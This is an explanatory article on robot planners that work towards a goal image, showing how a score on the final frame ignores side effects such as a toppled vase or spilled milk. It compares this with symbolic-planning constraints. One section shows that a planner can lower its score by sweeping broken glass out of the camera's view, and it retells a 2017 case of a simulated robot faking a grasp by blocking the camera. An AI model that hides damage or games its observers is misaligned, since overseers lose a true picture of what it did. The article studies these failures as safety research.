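# End-state goal images and the side effects of reaching them

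## How a robot plans towards a picture of the desired result

Engineers can specify a robot's task with a reward function (a formula that gives points for good outcomes), words, or demonstrations. In goal-image planning, someone instead supplies a goal image, which is a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the task, and a computer searches for movements that would make the camera's view match it. Much of the appeal is that people can give the robot a new task by supplying a new picture, without writing a formula or retraining the robot.

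In 2025, FAIR, an AI research group at Meta, published V-JEPA 2-AC, one of the most developed systems for planning towards a goal image. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used it to make robot arms grasp, carry and put down cups and boxes in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data.

### Images as numbers

Comparing two camera images pixel by pixel works badly for robots. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that large things in the picture, such as the robot's own arm, dominate the result. Planners therefore compare the images' latents instead. An image's latent is the list or grid of numbers that an encoder, a type of neural network, produces from the image. These numbers represent the state of the scene.

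In V-JEPA 2-AC the latent is a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers for each patch, or about 360,000 numbers. The encoder learned this representation from more than a million hours of internet video, by predicting the latents of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. No engineer assigned the numbers meanings such as "position of the cup". Training by prediction favours what a network can predict, such as the path of a moving object, over details it cannot, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

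A second network, the predictor, takes the current latent and an action and outputs the latent of the scene a moment later. Fed its own output and another action, it looks two moments ahead, then three. Encoder and predictor together form a world model, in the usage of Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*

Assran and colleagues trained their predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a table-top robot arm that people controlled remotely. Each frame came with the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand, so an action is a list of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in orientation and one for the gripper. They left out rewards, task descriptions and labels showing whether an attempt had succeeded. The model could therefore learn what follows from a movement,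 but it had no data on whether anyone would welcome the result.

The latent distance is the numerical difference between two latents, used as a measure of how far the scene is from the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC uses the L1 distance, which is calculated by subtracting one latent from the other number by number, dropping the minus signs and adding up the results. Suppose a latent had only three numbers and the latent of the goal image were (4, 1, 7). A scene with latent (4, 2, 5) would be at distance 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and a scene with latent (1, 1, 7) would be at distance 3 + 0 + 0 = 3. The total doesn't show which numbers differ, or what in the scene they reflect. Other systems square the differences before adding them, which gives 5 for the first scene and 9 for the second, so one large difference counts more than several small ones.

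### One planning step of V-JEPA 2-AC

At step $k$ the planner has the camera's current view and the goal image, which the encoder turns into the latents $z_k$ and $z_g$, respectively. The planner also has the hand's current position, orientation and grip, written $s_k$.

Now take a candidate plan, a sequence of $T$ actions $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_T$. The predictor $P$ works through the sequence and returns the latent of the scene as it expects it after the last action. The score of the plan is

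$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where the double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance. Assran and colleagues call this score an energy, and lower is better. It is a terminal cost, meaning a cost computed from the last predicted state of a plan only. The latents that the predictor passes through on the way serve as input for the next prediction and then drop out of the calculation.

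Nobody can score every possible plan, so the planner searches by sampling. It uses the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds:

1. For each number in the plan, start with a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Draw a large set of candidate plans at random from these curves.
3. Run every candidate through the predictor and compute its score.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest scores, and work out the mean and spread of their numbers.
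5. Refit the bell curves to that mean and spread, and draw again.

Each round narrows the curves around movements whose predicted results are close to the goal. After the last round, the planner returns the centres of the curves as its plan. The robot carries out the first action of that plan and discards the rest. Then the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again from there.

In a speed test, Assran and colleagues had the planner draw 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and look one action ahead ($T = 1$). These 8,000 predictions took 16 seconds on one graphics card for each movement of the arm. Planning with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took four minutes per movement with a tenth as many candidates. At Cosmos's speed, picking up one object and putting it down takes more than an hour.

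Replanning after each action corrects for prediction errors. For one reaching task, the team mapped the score over a range of single movements. The right movement was about 10 centimetres along one axis, but the lowest score was at about 5 centimetres in the same direction. A robot that moves 5 centimetres, looks again and replans will still reach the target. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of replanning in simulation in *DINO-WM*. On a task of steering through a door into the next room, their planner succeeded in 74 percent of trials when it planned once and executed the whole plan, and in 96 percent when it replanned along the way. They also tried following the slope of the score instead of sampling. Without replanning, this succeeded in 28 percent of trials at pushing a T-shaped block into position, compared with 86 percent for the cross-entropy method.

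On the real arms, V-JEPA 2-AC moved the hand to the pictured place in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65 percent of trials and a box in 25 percent. When also given two intermediate pictures, it picked up a cup and put it down in the pictured place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the design carries over to other systems. Apart from a cap on how far the hand may move in one action, pictures of the desired result are the only input that reflects what anyone wants.

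### How common the objective is

DINO-WM uses a general-purpose image encoder, DINOv2, and squares the differences between latents. It also scores a plan by the distance from the last predicted latent to the goal latent. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a much smaller system, does too. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained its encoder and predictor together on a single graphics card, with 15 million parameters in all. They describe its cost function as a "terminal latent goal-matching objective". Terver and colleagues, who wrote a general recipe for this family of systems, note that the cost function could include every intermediate prediction, but they use the last one in their own experiments.

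Papers from the autumn of 2026 treat ranking plans by the distance between their predicted end state and the goal as the normal way to plan. You et al. (2026) review five of the main systems, including DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWM, find that all of them use some form of this distance at the end of the plan, and call it a default. Liu, Fang et al. (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, describe the method as a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a controller. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, state that the latent distance is the only quantity that ranks the candidate plans. The planners in *Fast-JEPA* (2026), *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) and *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) also rank plans by their predicted end state.

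*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, is the largest test. It scaled the approach of V-JEPA 2-AC up to 8 billion parameters and trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. The planner still used the L1 distance at the end of the plan and received a single picture of the final state. The evaluation covered more than 50,000 episodes, in simulation and on a real arm. On the real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67 percent of trials, lifted them in 50 percent, and completed pick-and-place in 27 percent.

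| System | Source | Latent of one image | Distance at the end of the plan | Actions before replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Assran and colleagues | 16 × 16 patches, 1,408 numbers each | L1 | one |
| DINO-WM | Zhou and colleagues | 14 × 14 patches, 384 numbers each | squared | a set number |
| LeWorldModel | Maes and colleagues | 192 numbers | squared | a set number |
| RoboJEPA | Zholus and colleagues | 1,664 numbers per patch, for each camera | L1 | one (in simulation) |

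*Time-to-Goal* (2026) describes an implementation of LeWM that adds up the distance to the goal over the last few predicted latents, so not every planner scores only the last frame. Each term in the sum still compares a predicted scene with the same picture of the finished task.

Many of the recent papers criticise the score because the robot fails to reach the goal. You et al. list sixteen follow-ups to LeWM from 2026 alone, most of them prompted by the finding that latent distance is a poor guide to progress. In a simulated world of two rooms, LeWM's score has low points both at the goal and far from it, and the planner gets stuck in the distant ones. Success fell from 91 percent for goals 25 steps away to 27 percent for goals 75 steps away. You et al. instead measured distance along chains of neighbouring latents from the training data, which raised success at 75 steps to 95 percent. Mylonas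 and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, trained a small network to correct the latents before the comparison, and raised success from 54 to 98 percent in a similar two-room world. Liu et al. replaced the distant goal with a nearer target from recorded experience. With the same predictor and search method, average success on four tasks rose from 9 to 60 percent. All three repairs still judge a plan by where it ends.

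This evidence covers one line of research, planning with latent world models, and much of it comes from small simulated tasks. The terminal cost is the usual choice for robots that plan towards pictures, but many robots work differently. Vision-language-action models, for instance, take a written instruction and output movements directly, without a goal image. Zholus and colleagues ran one of these, $\pi_{0.5}$, on the same real-arm tasks. It did better than their planner at pick-and-place, scoring 53 percent, and far worse at grasping and lifting, though they caution against a direct comparison.

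### Side effects

Success, in all these figures, means that the hand or the object ended up where the picture showed it. A robot can manage that and still leave a mess. A side effect is a change the agent causes that the task did not call for. ("Agent" is the general word for a robot or program that acts in pursuit of a goal.)

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made this problem well known in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. It describes a robot that must move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. An objective that concerns one part of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may break something to save even a tiny amount of time.

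The designer could subtract points for the vase. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every such disruption in advance. The designer wanted something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense". They also suggest that side effects will be bad on average, because people tend to arrange a room the way they like it, so a disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better.

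The vase soon became a stock example. It appears again in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of miniature test environments, alongside scratched furniture and people whom the robot bumps into. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) adds the real case of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. That paper defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. The definition above deliberately leaves out "undesired", because some changes that a task did not call for are harmless and a few are welcome. Amodei and colleagues remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A planner may have information about whether the task called for a change but not about whether anybody minds it, or the reverse.

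### A mug, a vase and a carton of milk

For example, suppose a robot arm must move a mug from a kitchen counter to a shelf, and a glass vase and an open carton of milk are in between. To make the goal image, the owner puts the mug on the shelf by hand, takes a photograph with the robot's camera and puts the mug back. (Zholus and colleagues prepared their goal images in much the same way, by running the arm through a fixed motion and setting the object in place by hand.) The photograph shows the mug on the shelf and the vase and carton where they were before.

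Suppose the planner looks far enough ahead to get the mug to the shelf within one plan. Some of its candidate plans will lift the mug in an arc above both objects, some will carry it straight across at the height of the vase, and some will hit the carton with the arm's elbow. Zholus and colleagues tested their planner with a large kitchen appliance between the hand and its target, and with enough training the models found a way round, because a straight movement could not reach the target. A glass vase and a cardboard carton will not stop a robot arm, so the planner does not have to avoid them to get the mug to the shelf.

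This robot has more information than the one with the box, whose reward covered only the box. Its picture shows the vase and the milk carton, both upright. But the owner took the picture with a mug in mind, and gave the robot no other sign that they matter. What besides the picture could make the robot spare the vase and the carton?

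## Why a score on the final frame does not constrain the route

The planner in the mug example ranks its candidate plans by one number, the terminal cost. Write $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_T$ for the latents that the world model predicts along a plan, $z_g$ for the latent of the goal image and $D$ for any distance between latents. The cost of the plan is

$$C(\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_T) = D(\hat z_T, z_g).$$

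Two plans can begin in the same scene and end at the same predicted latent $\hat z_T$ but pass through different latents on the way. The right-hand side contains only $\hat z_T$ and $z_g$, which are the same for both plans, so the two costs are equal. *Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding et al., 2026) states the same equality for LeWM before adding a cost for the path.

The result holds for the L1 distance, the squared distance and any learned distance, even if the world model predicts perfectly. In the kitchen, one plan might carry the mug in an arc above the vase. Another might push the vase to the edge of the counter and back. Both end with the mug on the shelf and the vase in its place, so both get the same score, though only the second puts the vase at risk.

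The proof does not cover a vase that lies in pieces in the last predicted frame. If the camera can see the pieces, they change the latent and usually raise the cost. The discussion below covers how much protection this gives.

Some planners never predict the states along the route. *Fast-JEPA* trains its predictor to predict the final latent directly from the current latent and a complete action sequence. For ten rounds of 300 candidate plans, each with five action blocks, a step-by-step planner needs about 15,000 predictions, while Fast-JEPA needs about 3,000. It planned in 11 milliseconds, compared with 730 for LeWM. Checking for toppled vases would require predicting the intermediate states, which would lose much of the saving.

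A planner can fail far more often if the remedy is to compare every predicted scene with the goal image. *Time-to-Goal* tested this with a learned distance on a simulated task that centres on grasping a cube. The planner succeeded in 63.3 percent of trials when it scored only the last predicted scene, but in 4.0 percent when it averaged over all of them. The gripper has to travel to the cube and close on it before the scene looks much like the goal, and the average penalises those necessary steps. Averaging did no such harm on the three other tasks, and it beat LeWM's original score on all three.

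### What picks the route instead

Two routes that end in the same final frame get the same score, so something else determines which one a goal-image planner takes. That route may well be harmless, so the planner is not necessarily destructive.

The route depends partly on where the search begins. V-JEPA 2-AC starts from bell curves centred on no movement, so it rarely tries large sweeping motions. Fast-JEPA centres them on a plan proposed by a second network, trained to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, and keeps that plan as a candidate in every round. If the people who recorded the demonstrations steered around fragile things, the proposed plan may do so too. Later rounds can still replace it with a plan that ends slightly closer to the goal but passes through the vase.

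Averaging also affects the route. In each round, the cross-entropy method moves its curves to the mean of the best candidates. Suppose the vase stands straight ahead and two candidates tie for best. One swerves 10 centimetres to the left and then back, and the other does the same to the right. Their mean goes straight ahead, into the vase. The hand still ends up in the same place, so its share of the cost is unchanged. A search with many candidates will often settle on one side, but the terminal cost doesn't require it to.

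The horizon probably matters most. Liu and colleagues prove that a planner with a short horizon can refuse to take a detour even when its predictions and its search are perfect. Their example is a point that moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards a goal at $s = 2$. Its squared distance from the goal is

$$(s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2,$$

which is 15.3 at $s = -1.5$, 18 at $s = -1$ and 20 at $s = 0$, before it falls to zero at the goal. One plan of five actions can advance $s$ by at most 0.625. From $s = -1.5$ every plan that moves the point therefore ends farther from the goal than it started, and the best-scoring plan is to stay put, for ever. The same thing happened in their simulations. When the planner had to push a T-shaped block to a distant goal, 100 of its 125 failures were stalls. With nearer targets it succeeded 89 times, and every one of those successes included a detour. A short-sighted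 planner tends to go straight or get stuck, and on a crowded counter the straight line may run through the vase.

V-JEPA 2-AC looks only one action ahead, which makes it short-sighted but also gives it some protection. Each frame the robot reaches was the last frame of a plan, so the planner has compared its prediction of that frame with the goal image. The proof therefore applies only to what happens within a single movement, which covers at most about 13 centimetres. A movement that topples the vase is penalised as soon as it happens.

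But the penalty for toppling the vase may be too small to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a straight movement would bring the arm and the mug 40 units closer to their pictured positions but topple the vase, adding 10 units. A raised movement would spare the vase but bring them only 25 units closer. The planner would choose the straight movement, for a net gain of 30 units, because it accepts a toppled vase whenever extra progress elsewhere outweighs the penalty.

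### Damage beyond repair drops out of the choice

Replanning makes matters worse, because the planner takes this price into account only until the vase breaks. In the planner of Mylonas and Spyropoulos, the encoder divides the image into 256 patches with 1,280 numbers each, and the cost is the mean of all the squared differences. A cost of this kind splits into one part for each patch. Let $B$ be the patches that show the remains of the vase, and $d_i(a)$ the contribution of patch $i$ under plan $a$. Up to a constant factor,

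$$C(a) = \sum_{i \notin B} d_i(a) + \sum_{i \in B} d_i(a).$$

Once the vase is broken, every future the robot can reach contains its pieces. If they lie in the same place at the end of every candidate plan, the second sum is the same number $K$ for each plan. Adding $K$ to every score does not change the order of the plans, and the cross-entropy method uses only the order. The robot therefore moves as it would if the goal image did not include those patches.

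The vase in the goal image can therefore influence the robot only until the real vase breaks. The planner keeps no record of the damage earlier movements caused, and nothing in the score would make the robot stop, call for help or take more care with a second vase.

Whether damage is beyond repair depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose the vase is lying on its side, unbroken. To stand it up, the robot would have to reach for it, grasp it, lift it and turn it, which takes many actions. A planner that looks one action ahead has no candidate that ends with the vase upright, and the first movement toward the vase would take the hand away from its pictured position. A planner with a long enough horizon could find the repair and improve its score.

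The cancellation is exact only under the stated conditions. The robot may push the pieces around or cover them with its arm, and then their contribution varies. A plan that sweeps them out of view might even score better. Many encoders also mix information between patches, so the pieces can alter the numbers for other parts of the scene. LeWM has no patches at all, only one list of numbers. Suppose the pieces add a fixed list $b$ to the latent $x(a)$ that plan $a$ would otherwise reach. The squared distance becomes

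$$\lVert x(a) + b - z_g \rVert^2 = \lVert x(a) - z_g \rVert^2 + 2\, b \cdot (x(a) - z_g) + \lVert b \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every plan, but the middle term generally isn't, so the damage can change how the remaining plans rank, though not in a way that favours careful ones. Experiments would be needed to measure how large these effects are on a real robot. The formulas show only that the score has no built-in tendency to limit further damage.

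### Goals to achieve and conditions to maintain

Symbolic planning, an older branch of AI, has had terms since at least the 1990s for a distinction that a score on the final frame leaves out. A symbolic planner represents a scene as statements that are true or false, such as "the vase is intact", and an action as the statements it changes. Its users can distinguish a goal to achieve, which must be true at the end, from a condition to maintain, which must stay true throughout.

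*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Its second example is a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. The paper defines two instructions to prevent such harm. Let $W_0$ be the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after action $j$ of a plan with $n$ actions.

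- A plan satisfies `dont-disturb`(C) if, whenever C is true in $W_0$, it is also true in $W_j$ for every $j$ from 1 to $n$.
- A plan satisfies `restore`(C) if, whenever C is true in $W_0$, it is also true in $W_n$, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

`dont-disturb` also takes priority over the goal, which takes priority over `restore`. A program that can free disk space only by deleting protected files should therefore refuse the task, but one that can finish only by leaving a file uncompressed should go ahead.

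Weld and Etzioni build both protected conditions and `restore` into a planner. Before adding an action that threatens a protected condition, the planner looks for a way to remove the threat, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it. If it finds none, it rejects the action. It handles `restore` by first planning for the goal and then adding steps to clean up. Weld and Etzioni concede that this can fail because the first phase may choose an action whose side effects can't be cleaned up, even when a tidier action was available. The method also assumes that the planner has complete information and that nobody else acts.

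PDDL, the standard language of planning competitions, later gained similar distinctions. An ordinary PDDL goal concerns only the final state $S_n$. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes version 3, in which a goal can concern the whole sequence $S_0, \dots, S_n$. `at end` φ requires φ in $S_n$, `always` φ requires it in every state, and `sometime` φ requires it in at least one. One of its examples is a fragile block that must never have anything on top of it. `always` is slightly stricter than `dont-disturb` because it includes the starting state. If the milk carton is already lying on its side, no plan can satisfy a condition that it is always upright, whereas `dont-disturb` imposes no requirement in that case. Users can also mark a condition as a preference and set a penalty for violating it.

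Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study the simple case of a condition that must be false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during its search which states lead unavoidably to a violation, so it can backtrack before one occurs.

All these instructions require someone to name the condition. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, look for a default that works when no one has named one. They count as a side effect every statement whose truth value differs between the first and last states, unless the goal required the difference. The simplest careful plan minimizes the number of these side effects.

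Counting changes is a crude way to measure side effects. In one example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, which blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. An ordinary plan caused 17 side effects and put all three of the animals' possible goals out of reach. The plan with the fewest side effects had 13 and still blocked all three goals. Klassen and colleagues therefore also count how many goals of other agents become unreachable, and how many of their existing plans stop working. A plan that minimised lost goals blocked only one, though finding it took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

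All three counts compare the world before the plan with the world after it. If the truck oils a square and then cleans it, the square counts as unharmed. The definitions also assume that the animals set out only after the truck has finished. The counts therefore belong with `restore`, and would not include a robot pushing a vase to the edge of the counter and back.

The mug task looks like this in the language of symbolic planning:

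| What the owner wants | In planning terms | What the goal image supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The mug ends up on the shelf | goal, `at end` | the mug's final appearance |
| The vase never breaks | `dont-disturb` (vase intact) | the vase's final appearance |
| The carton never tips over | `dont-disturb` (carton upright) | the carton's final appearance |
| The carton is back in its place at the end | `restore` (carton in place) | the carton's final appearance |

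The picture reduces four different requests to the same requirement, that the final frame look like the picture. This drops the word "never" from the request about the carton. A robot could tip the carton over, spill the milk into the sink and stand the carton up again, and the last frame would still match.

A firm requirement on the final state would be enough to protect the vase, because broken glass doesn't mend and a vase that is whole at the end was never broken. But the goal image doesn't give the vase priority. The vase is one term in a sum that also includes the mug and the arm, so a better match on either of those can offset a broken vase. The planner also has no way to reject every candidate plan. It always selects the one with the lowest cost, and the robot carries it out.

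Klassen and colleagues note that their symbolic planning method needs a description rich enough to tell whether a vase is broken. The camera robot's latent, by contrast, may well reflect the state of the vase, but none of its numbers is labeled "intact".

### More pictures along the way

One goal picture may be too few. For pick-and-place, V-JEPA 2-AC receives three: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The planner works towards the first picture for 4 actions, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching whether or not the scene matches the current picture.

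In the kitchen, the pictures would show the mug in the gripper, beside the shelf and on the shelf. These are the scenes the owner wants after actions 4, 14 and 18, and the other 15 moments have no picture. The hand carries the mug past the vase and the carton during the middle ten actions, and the planner chooses each one by how close it brings the scene to the second picture. The owner could improve the route by adding a picture of the mug held high above the vase. The robot would then head for that point, but its route before and after it would still be unconstrained.

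In PDDL3 terms, a sub-goal image resembles a `sometime` constraint with a rough time attached, but the constraint on the carton has to be `always`. The extra pictures also don't give the vase a higher rank. If it breaks during the first four actions, the second and third pictures both still show it intact, and each comparison adds roughly the same amount to every candidate's score.

With enough goal images, the gaps between them become small. Liu and colleagues supply a new target at least every five actions. Their method searches recorded runs for a stretch that begins like the current image and ends like the goal, then uses the frame five actions into that stretch as the target. The recorded run then largely determines the route, so a robot that follows recordings of careful runs may avoid some side effects. But the search compares only the two ends of the stretch, so it doesn't check whether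 the recorded robot knocked anything over in between. The recording may also come from a counter without a vase.

An owner could fix more of the route by photographing the right scene for each of the 18 actions, with the arm and the mug in position. This would leave only the movement between photographs unconstrained, but the owner would have to demonstrate the whole task by hand, which a single goal image was supposed to avoid.

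## Damage and substitution that the final picture does not show

Even a photograph of every step can miss damage that is out of the camera's view. A robot could crack the back of the vase and still match all 18 pictures, because the crack would not appear in any of them.

Two states of the world are visually indistinguishable if they give the same image, or if they give different images that the encoder turns into the same latent. Write $x$ for the full state of the kitchen, $g(x)$ for the camera image and $E$ for the encoder. The terminal cost of ending in state $x$ is

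$$D(E(g(x)), z_g).$$

If $g(x) = g(x')$, then $E(g(x)) = E(g(x'))$, so ending in $x$ and ending in $x'$ get the same score for any choice of distance $D$. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove that any safety check that takes only the latent and the proposed action likewise gives the same result in both states. They add that a second encoder can recover details that the first one dropped, but not details missing from the image.

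Real camera images contain noise, so two are almost never exactly identical. In practice, a crack has no influence if it changes the latent much less than, say, moving the arm by a centimetre does.

Encoders can also omit large objects. Mootz and colleagues had a planner steer a ball through a simulated maze containing a block that was visible in the camera images. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, chosen so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. In the world model's latent, the two scenes of a pair were typically about 80,000 times closer together than scenes from different pairs. A safety check trained on this latent classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. With a separate encoder, trained on the same kind of images plus labels for safe and unsafe actions, the check classified both scenes correctly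 in 86 percent of pairs. The maze is a single small environment with 64-by-64-pixel images, and an encoder trained on a million hours of video may well keep more information.

### Four cases on the counter

Even if the robot could detect every difference between the last frame and the goal image, it would still miss most kinds of side effect.

| Case | Example on the counter | Does a perfect image comparison catch it? |
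|---|---|---|
| Damage undone before the end | The robot spills milk and wipes it up | No |
| Lasting damage in plain view | Pieces of the vase lie next to the carton | Yes |
| Lasting damage that is hidden | The vase has a crack at the back, a shard lies on the floor below the frame, or the milk has stood too close to a hot stove | No |
| Substitution | The robot breaks the vase and puts an identical one in its place | No |

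A puddle of milk that the robot wipes up is a side effect but not a collateral change, because it does not persist. This is often fine, since people spill things and wipe them up too. But the puddle matters if someone slips or the milk reaches a socket before the robot cleans it up, and the robot also risked being unable to do so. Wiping the counter doesn't put the milk back, either. The missing milk is lasting damage, and the opaque carton hides it until the owner next uses the milk.

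The picture does help with the pieces of the vase, but as described above, the planner may accept the penalty, and it compares latents instead of images.

Hidden damage may be out of the camera's view, like the shard on the floor, or inside an object, like the warmth of the milk. Some of it will show only long after the robot has taken its last frame, when somebody fills the vase and it leaks, or when the milk turns sour before its date.

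### When it matters which object it is

A goal image records only what things look like, so if the owner's vase is replaced with an exactly similar one in the same spot, the image matches both equally well. Whether a vase is the owner's depends on its history, which the image does not show. Philosophers call two such vases qualitatively identical, because they are exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because they are different objects.

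Many things can be replaced without giving anyone a reason to mind. If the robot ruins a carton of milk and replaces it with one of the same brand and date, the owner has lost only the price of a carton. If it breaks a plain drinking glass, setting out another from the same set may be the best thing it can do, though the owner would want to know that there is one fewer glass in the cupboard.

An heirloom is different because people value it for its past. A perfect copy of a grandmother's vase never belonged to her, but no sensor pointed at the two vases could tell them apart, since by assumption there is no difference to measure.

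A scalpel's history matters to a surgeon only as evidence of whether it carries bacteria. A scalpel that fell on the floor looks like one from a sealed packet, but a laboratory test could detect the difference. Any other sterile scalpel of the same type would serve the surgeon equally well.

A robot might replace someone's spilled white tablets with identical-looking ones from a neighbour's box. The replacements may contain a different drug or dose, which the final image would not show and which could injure whoever takes them. Even if the tablets are the same, the robot has left the neighbour short.

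Fetching a spare vase takes far more steps than current goal-image planners look ahead, so replacement that looks deliberate is not a near-term worry. Robots are more likely to mix up identical objects. Suppose two identical mugs stand on the counter, and the owner moves the left-hand one to the shelf for the goal photograph. If the robot moves the right-hand mug instead, the remaining mug is in the wrong place, and the score gets worse. But if the mugs stood side by side, the difference is small, and the robot can remove it by nudging the remaining mug.

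The closest measurements come from robots trained on a written instruction instead of a goal image. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which are networks that score a robot's behaviour from camera images and the instruction. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of trials in which the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures about the same. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 24 percent after Robometer training, compared with 10 percent after training on the simulator's record.

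Before training, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures almost as highly as successes, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Training therefore pushed the robot towards both outcomes. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube while a slightly different red cube stood nearby. In one arrangement, training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 percent. In two others it eliminated them, as Luo and colleagues had predicted from the scores.

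The images contained the information needed to tell these objects apart, because the drawers were in different places and the reds differed, but the scoring network failed to use it. Substitution by an exact lookalike would be harder to prevent, because a better network would not help.

### Hiding damage can improve the score

The penalty for a visibly broken vase has two parts, one for the vase missing from where the goal image shows it and one for the pieces lying where the image shows bare counter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the missing vase adds 12 units and the pieces add 9. If the arm sweeps the pieces off the counter and out of the frame, the penalty falls from 21 to 12, although there is now broken glass on the floor.

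Pieces that no plan moves don't affect which plan is chosen, but these affect the choice again, favouring plans that get them out of sight. Dropping them into a bin below the frame also brings the cost to 12, so the score doesn't favour cleaning them up over hiding them.

A planner that looks only one action ahead will rarely sweep the pieces away, because sweeping moves the arm from its position in the goal image. Covering the pieces with the arm has the same drawback if the goal image shows the arm somewhere else. Concealment is therefore most likely when it takes little extra movement, for instance when the pieces lie near the edge and in the arm's path. It requires no intention to deceive, since the planner has no separate representation of hiding something.

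Amodei and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2016. They wrote that a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it can't see through.

A year later a simulated robot did something similar. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

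The parallel is inexact, since that robot faked the task, whereas the one on the counter completes the task and hides a side effect. The fake grasp also developed over many rounds of training, with human judges approving it. A goal-image planner can find a plan that hides a side effect in a single search, without a judge or further training. The example still shows that watching the whole movement isn't enough, because the judges saw video clips rather than just a last frame, and the single viewpoint misled them.

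### Heat and other hazards a colour camera misses

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, built a simulation in which a vehicle can be damaged without looking damaged. The vehicle starts on a hot plate and heats up until it leaves. Too much heat counts as failure, but the colour image shows the burn only after the vehicle has left the plate. They gave the vehicle a latent safety filter, a component that uses a world model to check proposed actions and overrides those it predicts will lead to damage. With both colour and infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off the plate in time, but with colour images only, it kept the vehicle on the plate, where the burn never showed.

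They then tested the idea on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, where the wax was not to exceed 72 °C. The arm carried a colour camera and an infrared camera, and the team recorded 180 runs in which a person lifted the pan by remote control. They used these runs to train one world model and filter on colour images alone and another pair on both kinds of image. Both pairs were trained with overheating labels from the infrared camera. In the test, the robot's ordinary program held the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to override it and lift the pan. The filter that used both cameras did this in all 20 trials, while the one that used colour alone did it in 3 of 20.

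A standard accuracy figure would have hidden much of this problem. A simple classifier using the colour images correctly classified whether the wax was too hot in 87 percent of cases. When Kim and colleagues gave the safe and unsafe cases equal weight, the figure fell to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also estimated that the colour camera removed 22 percent of the uncertainty about overheating, while the infrared camera removed 80 percent.

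In the other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows the rice only after it has spilled onto the plate. The team trained its models on 650 runs, half of them with an empty bottle. In 50 tests with a full bottle, the model that used only the camera put the chance of a spill below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

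None of these robots planned towards a goal image, but the result also applies to planners that do, because the missing information never reached the encoder and because the rice model follows the design of DINO-WM, one of the goal-image planners described earlier. Filters that learn from labels can also miss hazards that the labels don't cover. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), for instance, the labels mark visible hazards, so there would be no label for the milk next to the stove.

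### More cameras, touch, heat and memory

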